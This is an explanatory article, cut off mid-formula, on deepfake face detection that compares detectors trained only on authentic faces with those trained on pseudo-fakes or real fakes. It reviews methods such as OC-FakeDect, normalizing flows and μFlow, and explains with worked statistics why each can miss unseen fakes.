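# Deepfake face detection: training only on authentic faces compared with training on paired real and fake samples

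## What each kind of detector learns

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that a neural network has generated or altered and that people can mistake for authentic. The word combines "deep learning" and "fake". *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) traces its spread to the end of 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in.

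A deepfake face detector is a program that takes a picture or video of a face and returns a number, which should be higher for fakes than for authentic faces. Almost all current detectors are neural networks that learn from examples. A network can learn from authentic faces alone and flag whatever departs from them, or it can learn from labeled authentic and fake faces and pick up whatever separates the two groups. Many research teams work somewhere in between, altering authentic faces with simple image editing and using the results in place of a generator's output. The choice of examples matters mainly for fakes that were unavailable at training time. Detectors tend to do well on the generators they learned from, but forgers can use others.

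### Composited and fully synthetic faces

A face swap puts one person's identity onto another person's head and keeps the pose, expression and surroundings of the original footage. Reenactment keeps the person's identity but makes their face follow someone else's expressions, gaze or head movements. Lip-syncing is a form of reenactment that alters only the mouth, to match another video or a soundtrack. Whole-face generation produces the entire picture from random numbers, a text prompt or a single still image.

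What a detector can find depends less on the forger's aim than on whether authentic pixels survive next to generated ones. Swaps, reenactments and lip-syncs usually alter a small area and leave the rest of the footage alone, as Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, point out. A network generates the face region, and ordinary software then pastes it into the original frame. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) writes that last step as a formula:

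I = M·F + (1 − M)·B

Here I is the finished image, F is the foreground (the manipulated face) and B is the background (the frame that receives it). M is the mask, a greyscale image of the same size with values from 0 to 1, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where M is 1 the pixel comes from F, and where M is 0 it comes from B. Along the mask's soft edge, the two mix. If M is 0.3 at a pixel whose brightness is 200 in F and 100 in B, the result is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130.

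Pasting a face into another image leaves evidence because every camera, compression program and generator adds its own faint noise pattern to an image. A composited fake contains two of these patterns, which meet at the edge of the mask. A fully synthetic face has no second source image and no mask edge, since one process made every pixel. The Face X-ray paper, whose method looks for this edge, acknowledged that the method might not work on entirely synthetic images, but treated this as a minor problem because fake news videos of the time usually needed blending.

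That reassurance no longer holds. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking in public, none with a pasted region. Human viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes. Nine published detectors scored between 44.0% and 69.7% on AUROC, a ranking measure on which chance is 50%. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) made a wider comparison across 19 datasets, grouped by how their fakes were made. The best earlier face detector averaged 96.2% on the ten composited datasets, but no earlier detector exceeded 78.1% on the five fully synthetic ones.

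Papers classify fakes differently. *Only Train Once* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates "deepfakes", including talking-face videos, from "synthetic faces" that depict nobody in particular. The TwinD comparison classifies a talking-head benchmark as entire-face synthesis because the benchmark's generators produce the whole frame. A result on "deepfakes" may therefore cover only composited fakes or fully generated ones as well, so readers have to check which datasets were used.

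### Three training regimes

Surveys from 2020 already divided the field by training data. Among detectors that do not look for a specific flaw, Mirsky and Lee distinguished classification from anomaly detection. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, covered image forensics more broadly and distinguished three kinds of method. Blind methods use only the image under examination, one-class methods need a stock of untampered material, and supervised methods need tampered material too. All three researchers expected models of authentic data to cope better with unknown forgeries. Verdoliva reasoned that any manipulation is "by definition an anomaly" and so should be detectable. The accuracy of supervised methods could fall close to chance when the test images came from an unrelated dataset.

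Here, x stands for what the detector measures in a face, in practice a long list of numbers that a network computes from the pixels. The term p(x | real) is how common x is among authentic faces, and p(x | fake) is how common it is among fakes.

A one-class detector trains without fakes. It models p(x | real) and flags a face when the value is too low. *μFlow* (2026) does this by fitting a normalizing flow, a network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one, to features of authentic faces. It then sets a likelihood cut-off from a significance level chosen by the designer, which is effectively the share of authentic faces the designer is willing to flag by mistake. Other one-class detectors don't compute an explicit density and instead score a face by its distance from normal, such as the error a network makes when reconstructing it. Any score that rises as a face departs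 from the model is called an anomaly score.

A supervised detector learns from samples with the labels "real" and "fake", where the fakes come from actual deepfake generators. Its score approximates the likelihood ratio p(x | fake) / p(x | real). The link runs through Bayes' rule. A network that minimises the standard classification loss learns to estimate the probability that x is fake, and the odds behind that probability are

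p(fake | x) / p(real | x) = [p(x | fake) / p(x | real)] × [share of fakes / share of authentic faces in training].

The second bracket is the same for every face, so ranking faces by the network's output is the same as ranking them by the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), flagging faces whose ratio exceeds a cut-off catches the most fakes of any rule that wrongly flags the same share of authentic faces. But the network estimated the numerator, p(x | fake), from its training fakes, so this guarantee does not cover fakes with a different distribution.

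Pseudo-fakes are authentic faces that have been blended, warped or otherwise edited without a generative model, to give the network an artificial second class. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) introduced the best-known kind, the self-blended image, made by blending a face with a slightly altered copy of itself. Training usually proceeds exactly as in the supervised case, except that the numerator of the likelihood ratio is p(x | pseudo-fake) instead of p(x | fake). The designer assumes that the edit leaves the same kind of trace as a forger's software would.

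Even a one-class detector makes an assumption about fakes. Flagging x when p(x | real) is low is the same as flagging it when c / p(x | real) is high, for any positive constant c, and that is the likelihood ratio for fakes spread evenly over every possible value of x. This assumption is vague, and it depends on the choice of features, because stretching or squeezing parts of the scale of x changes which faces are rare. The choice of network that computes x therefore determines much of what a one-class detector can find. In *DiffFake*, for example, Stamnas and Sanchez (2025) model pairs of authentic images of the same person with a mixture of three bell curves. They fit this density model without fakes, but the network that supplies its features had already been trained to tell authentic faces from pseudo-fakes.

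Papers disagree on whether such a system counts as one-class. Jiang and colleagues describe their detector as one-class and trained exclusively on authentic faces. However, it also trains on copies of those faces altered by three to five random disturbances, such as added noise, local blending or colour shifts, and treats these copies as outside the authentic class. Larue, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *SeeABLE*, also call their method one-class, although it learns to locate and identify edits in altered faces. They categorise self-blended images and Face X-ray as classification methods. Stamnas and Sanchez follow them and list SeeABLE with the anomaly detectors, whereas Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, list it with self-blended images among the pseudo-fake methods.

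The labels matter less than whether the training data included output from a deepfake generator and whether it included pseudo-fakes. A detector trained without generator output is real-only, but it is strictly one-class only if it was also trained without pseudo-fakes. By these definitions, SeeABLE and the detector of Jiang and colleagues are real-only detectors that use pseudo-fakes.

### An example with one feature

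Suppose a detector measures one number x, perhaps the amount of fine-grained noise in the skin, scaled so that authentic faces follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Generator A adds too much noise, so its faces follow N(2,1). Generator B smooths the skin, so its faces follow N(−2,1). Each rule below is allowed to flag 5% of authentic faces.

For a supervised detector trained on A's fakes, the likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2). This increases steadily with x, so the best rule is a single cut-off. A cut-off of 1.645 flags 5% of authentic faces, about 64% of A's fakes and roughly one in 7,500 of B's. At x = −2, a typical value for B, the ratio is exp(−6). An authentic face is about 400 times as likely as one of A's fakes to produce that value, so the detector wrongly classifies a typical B fake as authentic with high confidence.

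A one-class detector is not trained on A's faces. It flags rare values, those above 1.96 or below −1.96, and catches about 52% of A's faces and 52% of B's. Covering B lowers the detection rate on A by 12 percentage points.

A supervised detector could also have learned the two-sided rule. If the training set has equal numbers of fakes from A and B, the ratio rises as x moves away from zero in either direction, and the best rule at 5% is again ±1.96. Training on pseudo-fakes gives the same rule if the editing pushes x up and down by similar amounts. If the editing only adds noise, the network learns the same cut-off as a detector trained only on fakes from A, and misses the same fakes.

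Generator C's faces are harder to detect. They follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so they fall where most authentic faces do and tend to be more typical than real ones.

| Rule, with 5% of authentic faces flagged | Caught from A | Caught from B | Caught from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 1.645 (learned from A) | 64% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| x above 1.96 or below −1.96 (one-class) | 52% | 52% | 0.01% |

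C is a counterexample to the claim that every manipulation is an anomaly, because its output is fake but not unusual on the feature that the detector measures. Training on samples from C would help a little. The best rule would then flag values within about 0.06 of zero, which catches 10% of the fakes but also flags 5% of authentic faces. Doing better would require a different feature. Similar cases can arise in practice. In a generative adversarial network, for years the usual way to make synthetic faces, the generator trains against a second network until that network can no longer distinguish the generator's output from authentic samples. This pushes the output towards the middle of the authentic distribution on any feature the second network can use.

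### Measuring a detector

The percentages in the table are true-positive rates, the share of fakes that a detector flags at a given threshold. The 5% is the false-positive rate, the share of authentic faces that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. For generator A, raising it until only 1% of authentic faces score above it reduces the true-positive rate from 64% to 37%.

Most papers avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all possible thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random authentic face. The rule learned from A has an AUROC of 92% on A, 8% on B and 50% on C. The one-class detector, with distance from zero as the anomaly score, has an AUROC of 86% on A, 86% on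 B and 30% on C.

Values below 50% mean that the detector ranks fakes as more authentic than authentic faces. DFD-FCG, a detector that examines several frames at once, scored 34.5% on the commercial generators in the tests by Shykula and colleagues. Some papers also report the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of authentic faces flagged as fake. The rule learned from A has an equal error rate of 16% when tested on A.

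A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. The detector with the 92% AUROC above misses more than a third of the fakes when it flags one authentic face in twenty. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) gives an example from AI-generated images in general. On one collection, its detector found 17.8% of the generated images at a fixed threshold, and between 25.6% and 39.0% at three thresholds set from authentic images. The AUROC was the same in every case because changing the threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks the images.

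The usual training set is FaceForensics++, or FF++. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 YouTube videos for it, nearly all showing the face from the front, and screened them by hand to exclude covered faces. They used 720 for training, 140 for validation and 140 for testing. In the version now in common use, each video has four fakes, each made with a different program. DeepFakes swaps identities with a neural network, FaceSwap swaps them with computer graphics, and Face2Face and NeuralTextures change expressions. The training portion has 720 authentic videos and 2,880 fakes, or 3,600 videos in all, and most researchers use the lightly compressed copy. If training draws on all the videos equally, the second bracket in the odds formula is 4, which raises every score without changing their order.

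All the fakes in FF++ are composited. Each is also paired with the authentic video it was made from, which helps keep a network from learning shortcuts such as differences in background.

Two of the four programs, DeepFakes and FaceSwap, provide a real example of generators A and B. In the Face X-ray experiments, Xception, a standard image classifier, trained only on authentic videos and DeepFakes videos. It reached an AUROC of 99.4% on new DeepFakes videos and 49.1% on FaceSwap videos. A second network, HRNet, scored 99.3% and 39.2% in the same test. DeepFakes and FaceSwap both swap faces, and both were applied to the same source footage.

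Testing on FF++ has become uninformative. The best detector in the 2025 study by Yermakov and colleagues averages 98.9% there, and the team found the validation videos so similar to the training videos that validation results did not indicate how well a detector would perform on other datasets. The standard protocol is therefore to train on FF++ and test on other datasets, such as Celeb-DF-v2, a 2020 collection of celebrity face swaps. The program samples 32 frames from each video, finds and aligns the largest face, crops it with a margin and scores each frame. It averages the frame scores to score the video, and the AUROC is calculated from the video scores.

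Under this protocol, the new dataset differs in cameras, people and compression as well as generators, so a low score does not show which difference caused it. A high score is also ambiguous, because most of the usual test sets contain composited fakes. A network that has learned to find the edge of a mask will do well on all of these, however many unseen generators they include, and the Alpha Blending study argues that this is largely what detectors trained on FF++ do. DFD-FCG fits this description, scoring 94.3% on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 set with 22 generators, but 49.8% on the fully synthetic clips of DF26.

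## Modelling authentic face images without any fakes

A one-class detector for still images models how chosen features vary among authentic faces, then gives each new face an anomaly score based on how far it departs from that model.

The features can be the pixels themselves. A colour crop of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 values, but most of their variation comes from identity, pose, hair and lighting, and very little from forgery. Many designers therefore pass the face through a network already trained on another task, such as naming objects in photographs, and use the numbers from one of its later layers as the features. If that network is "frozen", meaning its weights are left unchanged, only the model on top of it learns from authentic faces.

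*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) divides the models into those that draw a boundary around normal data, those that reconstruct it and those that estimate its density. All of them estimate, directly or indirectly, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the normal data. In the example with generators A and B, this region ran from −1.96 to 1.96.

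### Drawing a boundary

Support vector data description, or SVDD, puts a small ball around the features of the authentic faces. For n training faces with features x₁ to xₙ, it looks for the centre c and radius R that minimise

R² + (1/νn) · Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²).

The first term penalises a large ball, and the second penalises each face outside it. The designer sets ν, a number between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training faces outside the ball. With 1,000 faces and ν = 0.05, at most 50 are outside. The anomaly score of a new face is ‖x − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the ball.

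Shrinking the ball helps guard against unseen fakes. Ruff and colleagues derive the R² term from the assumption, introduced in the first section, that anomalies are spread evenly over the feature space, so a larger ball contains more of them.

A ball fits badly if authentic faces form several clusters, for example one for each type of camera. A kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two faces are, solves this by placing the faces implicitly in a much larger space. A ball in that space can correspond to a curved or even a divided boundary among the original features. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) uses a flat boundary in the larger space and pushes it as far from the origin as it can while keeping most faces on the far side. Writing Φ(x) for a face's position in that space, it minimises

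½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) · Σ max(0, ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ))

over the direction w and the offset ρ, and scores a new face by ρ − w·Φ(x). With the widely used Gaussian kernel, this method and SVDD are equivalent.

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ, and trains the network to bring all authentic faces close to one point:

(1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a regularisation term.

The score is the distance from φ(x) to c. Without the regularisation term, the network can reach a loss of zero by returning c for every input, which gives every fake a score of zero too. Researchers call this feature collapse and prevent it by freezing the network, restricting its architecture, adding a reconstruction task or penalising outputs that vary too little. Training on artificial negative examples also prevents collapse, but the detector is then no longer strictly one-class.

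### Reconstruction error and OC-FakeDect

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder e compresses a face into a short code, and the decoder d rebuilds the face from the code. Training minimises the average of

‖x − d(e(x))‖²

over authentic faces, and the same quantity serves as the anomaly score. The designer hopes that the network will rebuild authentic faces well and fakes badly, because it has had no practice on fakes. The code has to be short, or otherwise restricted, because an unrestricted network could copy any input and achieve zero error on everything.

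In 2020 Khalid and Woo, in *OC-FakeDect*, applied this idea to FF++ with a variational autoencoder. The encoder in such a network gives each face a range of codes, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). During training the network draws a code at random from that range, z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the decoder turns z into a rebuilt face x′. The loss is

KL[N(μ(x), σ(x)²) ‖ N(0,1)] + ‖x − x′‖².

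The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single code number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. This term keeps the codes of all faces in one region, so the network cannot memorise each face by giving it a code far from the others.

Khalid and Woo trained the network on 30,000 authentic faces from FF++, scaled to 100 × 100 pixels, and compared two anomaly scores. The image score is the root-mean-square difference between the input x and the rebuilt face x′. For the code score, they fed x′ through an encoder and measured the difference between μ(x) and μ(x′). They expected the code score to work better because the second encoding should recover the features of an authentic face but not those of a fake.

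Each test used 500 authentic faces and 500 fakes. The tests covered the four FF++ programs and the DeepFakeDetection collection, in which Google and Jigsaw altered videos of 28 actors. The table gives accuracy, the share of all faces classified correctly. The results for Xception, the supervised detector, come from the original FF++ tests of models trained on low-quality video.

| Fakes in the test | Plain autoencoder | OC-FakeDect, image score | OC-FakeDect, code score | Xception |
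|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTextures | 54.6% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepFakes | 49.2% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 96.4% |
| FaceSwap | 48.2% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| Face2Face | 47.8% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepFakeDetection | 66.9% | 98.0% | 98.2% | not tested |

The plain autoencoder performed close to chance on all four FF++ programs. Khalid and Woo thought the variational network did better because it learned a distribution instead of only learning to copy its input. The code score added at most about two percentage points.

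These accuracies are probably higher than a user could have obtained, because of how Khalid and Woo set the thresholds. In their method section, they set the threshold at the 80% point of the authentic scores, which should flag about 20% of authentic faces in every test. But in the results for the code score, the proportion flagged ranges from 2.6% on DeepFakeDetection to 28.8% on Face2Face, and is always close to the proportion of fakes missed. This is because, according to the results caption, they used the scores of the real and fake test images to set a different threshold for each collection. The accuracy is therefore roughly 100% minus the equal error rate, and finding that threshold requires labelled fakes of the kind under test. Someone who does not know which program made a fake needs a single threshold for all of them. To catch 71% of the Face2Face fakes, that threshold would have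 to be low enough to flag about 29% of authentic faces.

The 98.2% on DeepFakeDetection may also partly reflect differences between YouTube videos and the footage of the dataset's 28 actors. Khalid and Woo describe YouTube videos as their source of authentic faces and mention no unaltered footage of the actors, so the authentic test faces may have come from YouTube too.

Six years later OC-FakeDect did much worse on newer fakes. For comparison, *μFlow* retrained it on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-resolution portraits, and tested it on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ and on the output of recent generators. Its accuracy was 48.9% on generative adversarial networks, 62.9% on closed-source diffusion models and 60.4% on open-source ones, for an average of 57.4%. (Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step.) *μFlow* suggests that modern fakes resemble authentic faces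 closely enough to produce similar reconstruction errors. The drop may also have other causes, because the authentic test faces came from a different collection than the training faces, and the new fakes were generated whole while the FF++ fakes were composited.

### Why an autoencoder can also rebuild fakes

An autoencoder that works well on unfamiliar authentic faces must have learned how faces in general look. A good fake has the same eyes, skin tones and shadows, so the autoencoder can reconstruct those too. A faint texture may give the fake away, but a short code tends to discard faint texture from authentic and fake faces alike. Reconstruction error then depends mostly on things like hair and background, which have nothing to do with forgery.

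Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the problem can be much worse than this. They started with principal component analysis, which compresses data by projecting it onto the few directions along which it varies most. Write V for the matrix whose columns are those directions. The rebuilt version of a row of features a is aVVᵀ. For any point on the surface that these directions span, a = cVᵀ for some code c, and since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

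aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The error is exactly zero, however large c is. The surface continues forever, even though the training data covers only a small part of it.

Suppose faces have two features and authentic faces lie near the diagonal between (0, 0) and (5, 5). The model compresses each face to its position along the diagonal. It rebuilds an authentic face at (3, 2) as (2.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.5. A fake at (50, 50) is about ten times as far from the origin as the furthest authentic faces, but it lies on the same diagonal, so the model rebuilds it perfectly and gives it a lower anomaly score than the authentic face.

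The proof also covers autoencoders with a single linear layer on each side. Deeper networks can behave similarly because most use units that output either zero or a linear function of their input. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on and off, which leaves the network linear from there outwards. To test a realistic case, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of only two numbers. They then searched the possible codes for images that the network would rebuild well. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. A code of two numbers is too short to let the network copy its input, so copying, which other researchers had blamed for such failures, cannot explain this one.

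The failure did not occur in every run. It depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes concluded that a designer who has only normal data cannot tell whether a given network will fail. They recommend searching for such badly scored images before relying on an autoencoder. Their examples came from a deliberate search, so they do not measure how often a deepfake would go undetected.

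In *A Comparative Study on Discriminative and One–Class Learning Models for Deepfake Detection*, Ivanovska and Štruc (2021) compared two detectors on three face-swap datasets. They trained GANomaly, an anomaly detector that scores images by reconstruction error, on authentic faces, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on both authentic faces and fakes. When the training and test faces came from the same dataset, GANomaly had AUROCs of 88.0%, 86.8% and 74.6%, compared with 94.7%, 96.6% and 93.8% for ResNet-50. The fakes that only GANomaly missed had unusual lighting or flaws that were faint or could pass for skin spots. Ivanovska and Štruc thought that GANomaly had probably reconstructed the flaws successfully.

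GANomaly's performance dropped less than ResNet-50's when each model was tested on the other two datasets. It beat ResNet-50, which had learned from fakes in a different dataset, in all six combinations, but its average AUROC was still weak at 72.1%, against 59.6% for ResNet-50. The quality of the fakes also seems to have mattered more than the match between training and test faces. A GANomaly model trained on Celeb-DF scored 74.6% on that dataset's fakes and 77.2% on the cruder fakes of UADFV, an older dataset.

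### Density models and normalizing flows

Density models estimate p(x | real) explicitly and use −log p(x | real) as the anomaly score. The simplest fits a single multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Faces are then ranked by their squared Mahalanobis distance,

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which measures how far x is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to d² on an independent feature with standard deviation 1, but only 0.25 on one with standard deviation 10.

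Real features rarely follow a Gaussian. Classical methods that allow any shape need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. A normalizing flow gets around this with a chain of invertible layers, f, that turns the features x into an equally long list z with a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard normal. The density of x is

p(x | real) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|.

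J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the slopes of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. If f doubles the volume there, the density at x is twice the density at z. Training adjusts f to make the average log density of the authentic faces as high as possible. Unlike an autoencoder, a flow discards no information about the input, and it gives an exact density for any input.

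### Abnormal images with high likelihood

An exact density may not be a useful anomaly score. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, a density ratio of roughly 2 to the power of 3,300 in favour of the house numbers. A flow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Two other kinds of density model, including a variational autoencoder, failed in the same way, and averaging five flows did not help.

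At first the stretching factor seemed to be responsible, since it was much larger for house numbers. But the problem remained when the researchers built a flow in which this factor is the same for every image. For that flow they derived an approximate formula for how much higher the average log density of the new images is:

(1/2σ²) · Σ α²(v_train − v_new).

The sum runs over the three colour channels, v is the variance of the pixels in a channel, σ² is the variance of the flow's simple distribution, and α depends on the flow's weights. The formula assumes that both sets of images have the same mean, which was roughly true here. The house numbers had lower pixel variance than the CIFAR-10 photographs in all three channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1), so the result is positive whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues say the house numbers "sit inside" the training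 data. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

The same thing happens with generator C in the first section, whose fakes had half the standard deviation of authentic faces on a single feature. More features make this worse. With 100 independent features of this kind, the squared distance from the mean averages 100 for authentic faces (standard deviation about 14) and 25 for C's fakes (standard deviation about 3.5). The detector would rank practically every fake as more authentic than every authentic face.

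But a squared distance of 25 is itself abnormal, because in high dimensions almost no samples lie near the point of highest density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether a likelihood is typical of authentic data, so that a value can be suspicious for being too high as well as too low. This test solved several of the difficult cases from their earlier paper, but it cannot separate fakes from authentic faces when their likelihoods are similar.

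*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reported that likelihood falls as images become more complex, and proposed a score that corrects for complexity. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the failure to the way common flows process pixels. Each layer predicts some of the pixels from the others and assigns a high likelihood when the prediction is good. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whether the image shows a face or a house number, so the flow learns to predict pixels well in almost any smooth image. Deepfakes with overly smooth skin could receive high likelihoods for the same reason, although none of these experiments used deepfakes.

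Training on more authentic images does not remove the difficulty in principle. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density exists that matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the model learns.

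Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, went further and argued that even the true density would not be enough, because changing the scale of the features changes which values are rare. As an extreme case, each value x in the one-feature example can be replaced with the share of authentic faces that fall below it. This keeps the values in the same order and loses no information, but it spreads authentic faces evenly between 0 and 1. Every face then has a density of exactly 1, so a rule that flags low density would flag none of them.

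Better features can help a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through a frozen network trained to recognise objects, and trained flows on its 1,792 features instead of the pixels. The flow trained on celebrity faces now separated them from both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC close to 100%, but the flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 73% against house numbers. These features describe what a picture shows, which is enough to tell a face from a house number. Deepfakes and authentic photographs both show faces, so a deepfake detector needs features that also retain traces of how the picture was made.

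### μFlow

*μFlow*, published in June 2026, applies a flow to the features of a frozen ResNet-50, which was trained to classify everyday objects in ImageNet. In a two-dimensional plot of these features, individual authentic faces and individual fakes overlap. When the researchers first averaged many images of each kind pixel by pixel, the features of the averaged images formed separate clusters for authentic faces and fakes. Averaging blurs out what is particular to each person and keeps what the images have in common, including any regular trace of a generator.

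A detector has to judge one image at a time, so it cannot use averages directly. Instead, the researchers use them to define the flow's target:

1. Draw 500 authentic faces at random from FFHQ, average them, and compute the ResNet-50 features of the average. Repeat this many times.
2. Fit a Gaussian with mean μ* and covariance Σ* to the features of the averages.
3. Train a flow f to map the features x of single authentic faces onto this Gaussian, in place of the usual standard normal.
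4. Score a new face by how unlikely its features are under the flow.

The loss follows from the density formula for flows. With z = f(x) and D features, the log density of the target is

log p_Z(z) = C − ½d²(z), where d²(z) = (z − μ*)ᵀ Σ*⁻¹ (z − μ*)

and C = −½(D log 2π + log det Σ*). Adding the log of the stretching factor gives the log density of a single face:

log p(x | real) = C − ½d²(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

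Training maximises the average of this over authentic faces. C does not depend on the flow, so it drops out, and changing the sign gives the loss:

average over authentic faces of [½d²(f(x)) − log |det J(x)|].

The first part pulls authentic faces towards the centre of the target. On its own, it would map every face to μ*, the same collapse as in Deep SVDD. The second part prevents this, because squeezing faces together makes the determinant small and the loss large. The bracketed quantity is also the natural anomaly score. The paper omits the ½ from its formula for the score but keeps it in the formula for the threshold. The omission is probably a misprint, because d² is large for any face when there are many features, so applying both formulas literally would flag nearly every face.

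The derivation covers only authentic faces. Lowering the loss raises their likelihood, which brings them closer to the target, but no term in the loss pushes fakes away. During training, the flow never receives a fake or an average of fakes, so it could map fakes onto the same region as authentic faces. The researchers acknowledge that training does not act directly on the distance for fakes, and they rely on experiments to show that fakes end up further from the target.

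The main experiment is an ablation that changes only the target distribution. Accuracy was 59.9% with a standard normal as the target and 94.7% with the Gaussian fitted to the averages. The gap was similar under two other decision rules. When a one-class SVM replaced the threshold, accuracy was 62.1% with the standard target and 93.9% with the fitted one. A rule that compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are gave 59.1% and 94.2%.

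A gain of almost 35 percentage points is hard to explain from the loss. Take a single feature on which authentic faces have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the flow be a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, with a positive slope. If the target has mean μ* and standard deviation σ*, the loss is lowest when a = σ*/s and the line maps m to μ*. The squared distance of a new face from the centre of the target is then

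d² = (x − m)²/s².

Neither μ* nor σ* appears in the result, so in theory the choice of target makes no difference. The same holds for any number of features if the flow can convert one Gaussian into another, because it can then compensate for a change of target without altering the density of any face. The gain must therefore come from practical limits, such as what the flow's layers can represent or where training starts and stops, and the ablation does not separate these. Repeating the ablation with several random starts and a different type of flow would show whether averaging causes the gain.

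The flow cannot create a difference between real and fake features either. Because it is invertible, the likelihood ratio p(fake features) / p(real features) is the same for each face before and after the mapping. If the 94.7% figure is right, single-face ResNet-50 features already contained enough information to identify most of these fakes, and the overlap in the two-dimensional plot was misleading.

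Although *μFlow* trains without fakes, they probably influenced its design. The researchers chose to average 500 faces at a time after measuring how well clusters separate, which they took as a sign of how well the features distinguish real from fake. The separation score was 0.72 for 500 faces and 0.74 for 700, and they chose the smaller number to save computing time. They also kept the threshold setting that gave the best accuracy, and calculating accuracy requires labelled fakes.

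The 94.7% is the average of 90.3% on generative adversarial networks, 96.8% on closed-source diffusion models and 96.9% on open-source ones. In the same tests, μFlow had a higher average accuracy than supervised detectors tested on unfamiliar generators. All the fakes were fully synthetic still images, so the tests did not cover composited fakes, which may barely change a frozen network's features.

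## Modelling a real person's speech, movement and identity

A deepfake can look normal in every frame and still break a relation that holds in authentic footage. For example, the lips may not match the words, or the head may not move as that person's head usually does. A detector trained only on authentic video can learn such a relation and use the size of the mismatch as its anomaly score. *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* (2023) treats this as checking the claims implied by publishing a clip, such as that a certain person appears in it or that its picture and sound come from the same event. In a deepfake, at least one of these claims is false.

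These detectors need more than a picture of a face. A detector that checks only one relation will miss any fake that preserves that relation.

| Relation | What the detector needs at test time | Fakes that can preserve the relation |
|---|---|---|
| The lips match the sound | A clip with speech and a visible mouth | A well-synchronised dub, or a face swap that keeps the original soundtrack and mouth movements |
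| The face, voice or movement matches a known person | The claimed identity and authentic footage of that person | A fake that changes only a few words or lip movements in the person's own footage |
| Two frames of a face differ in a natural way | Several frames with different poses or expressions | A clip whose flaws stay the same from frame to frame, or that has none |

### Agreement between lips and sound

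Feng, Chen and Owens (2023), in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector of this kind on authentic talking faces alone. The detector models how the delay between lip movements and sound changes over time. Measuring the delay alone would not be enough, because recording and encoding errors often shift the whole soundtrack of an authentic video by a few frames.

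It uses two networks. The first compares a short piece of video Vᵢ with a short piece of sound Aⱼ and returns a number φ(Vᵢ, Aⱼ) for how well they fit. The formula

S(i, j) = exp φ(Vᵢ, Aⱼ) / Σₖ exp φ(Vᵢ, Aₖ)

turns these numbers into probabilities, where k runs from 15 frames before the picture to 15 frames after it. Each video frame thus gets a probability for each of 31 possible delays. Training minimises the average of −log S(i, i), which rewards the network for choosing the sound from the same moment as the picture.

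The second network reads the delay probabilities of earlier frames and predicts those of the next one. If xⱼ is the actual probability of delay j and x̂ⱼ the predicted one, the error for a frame is

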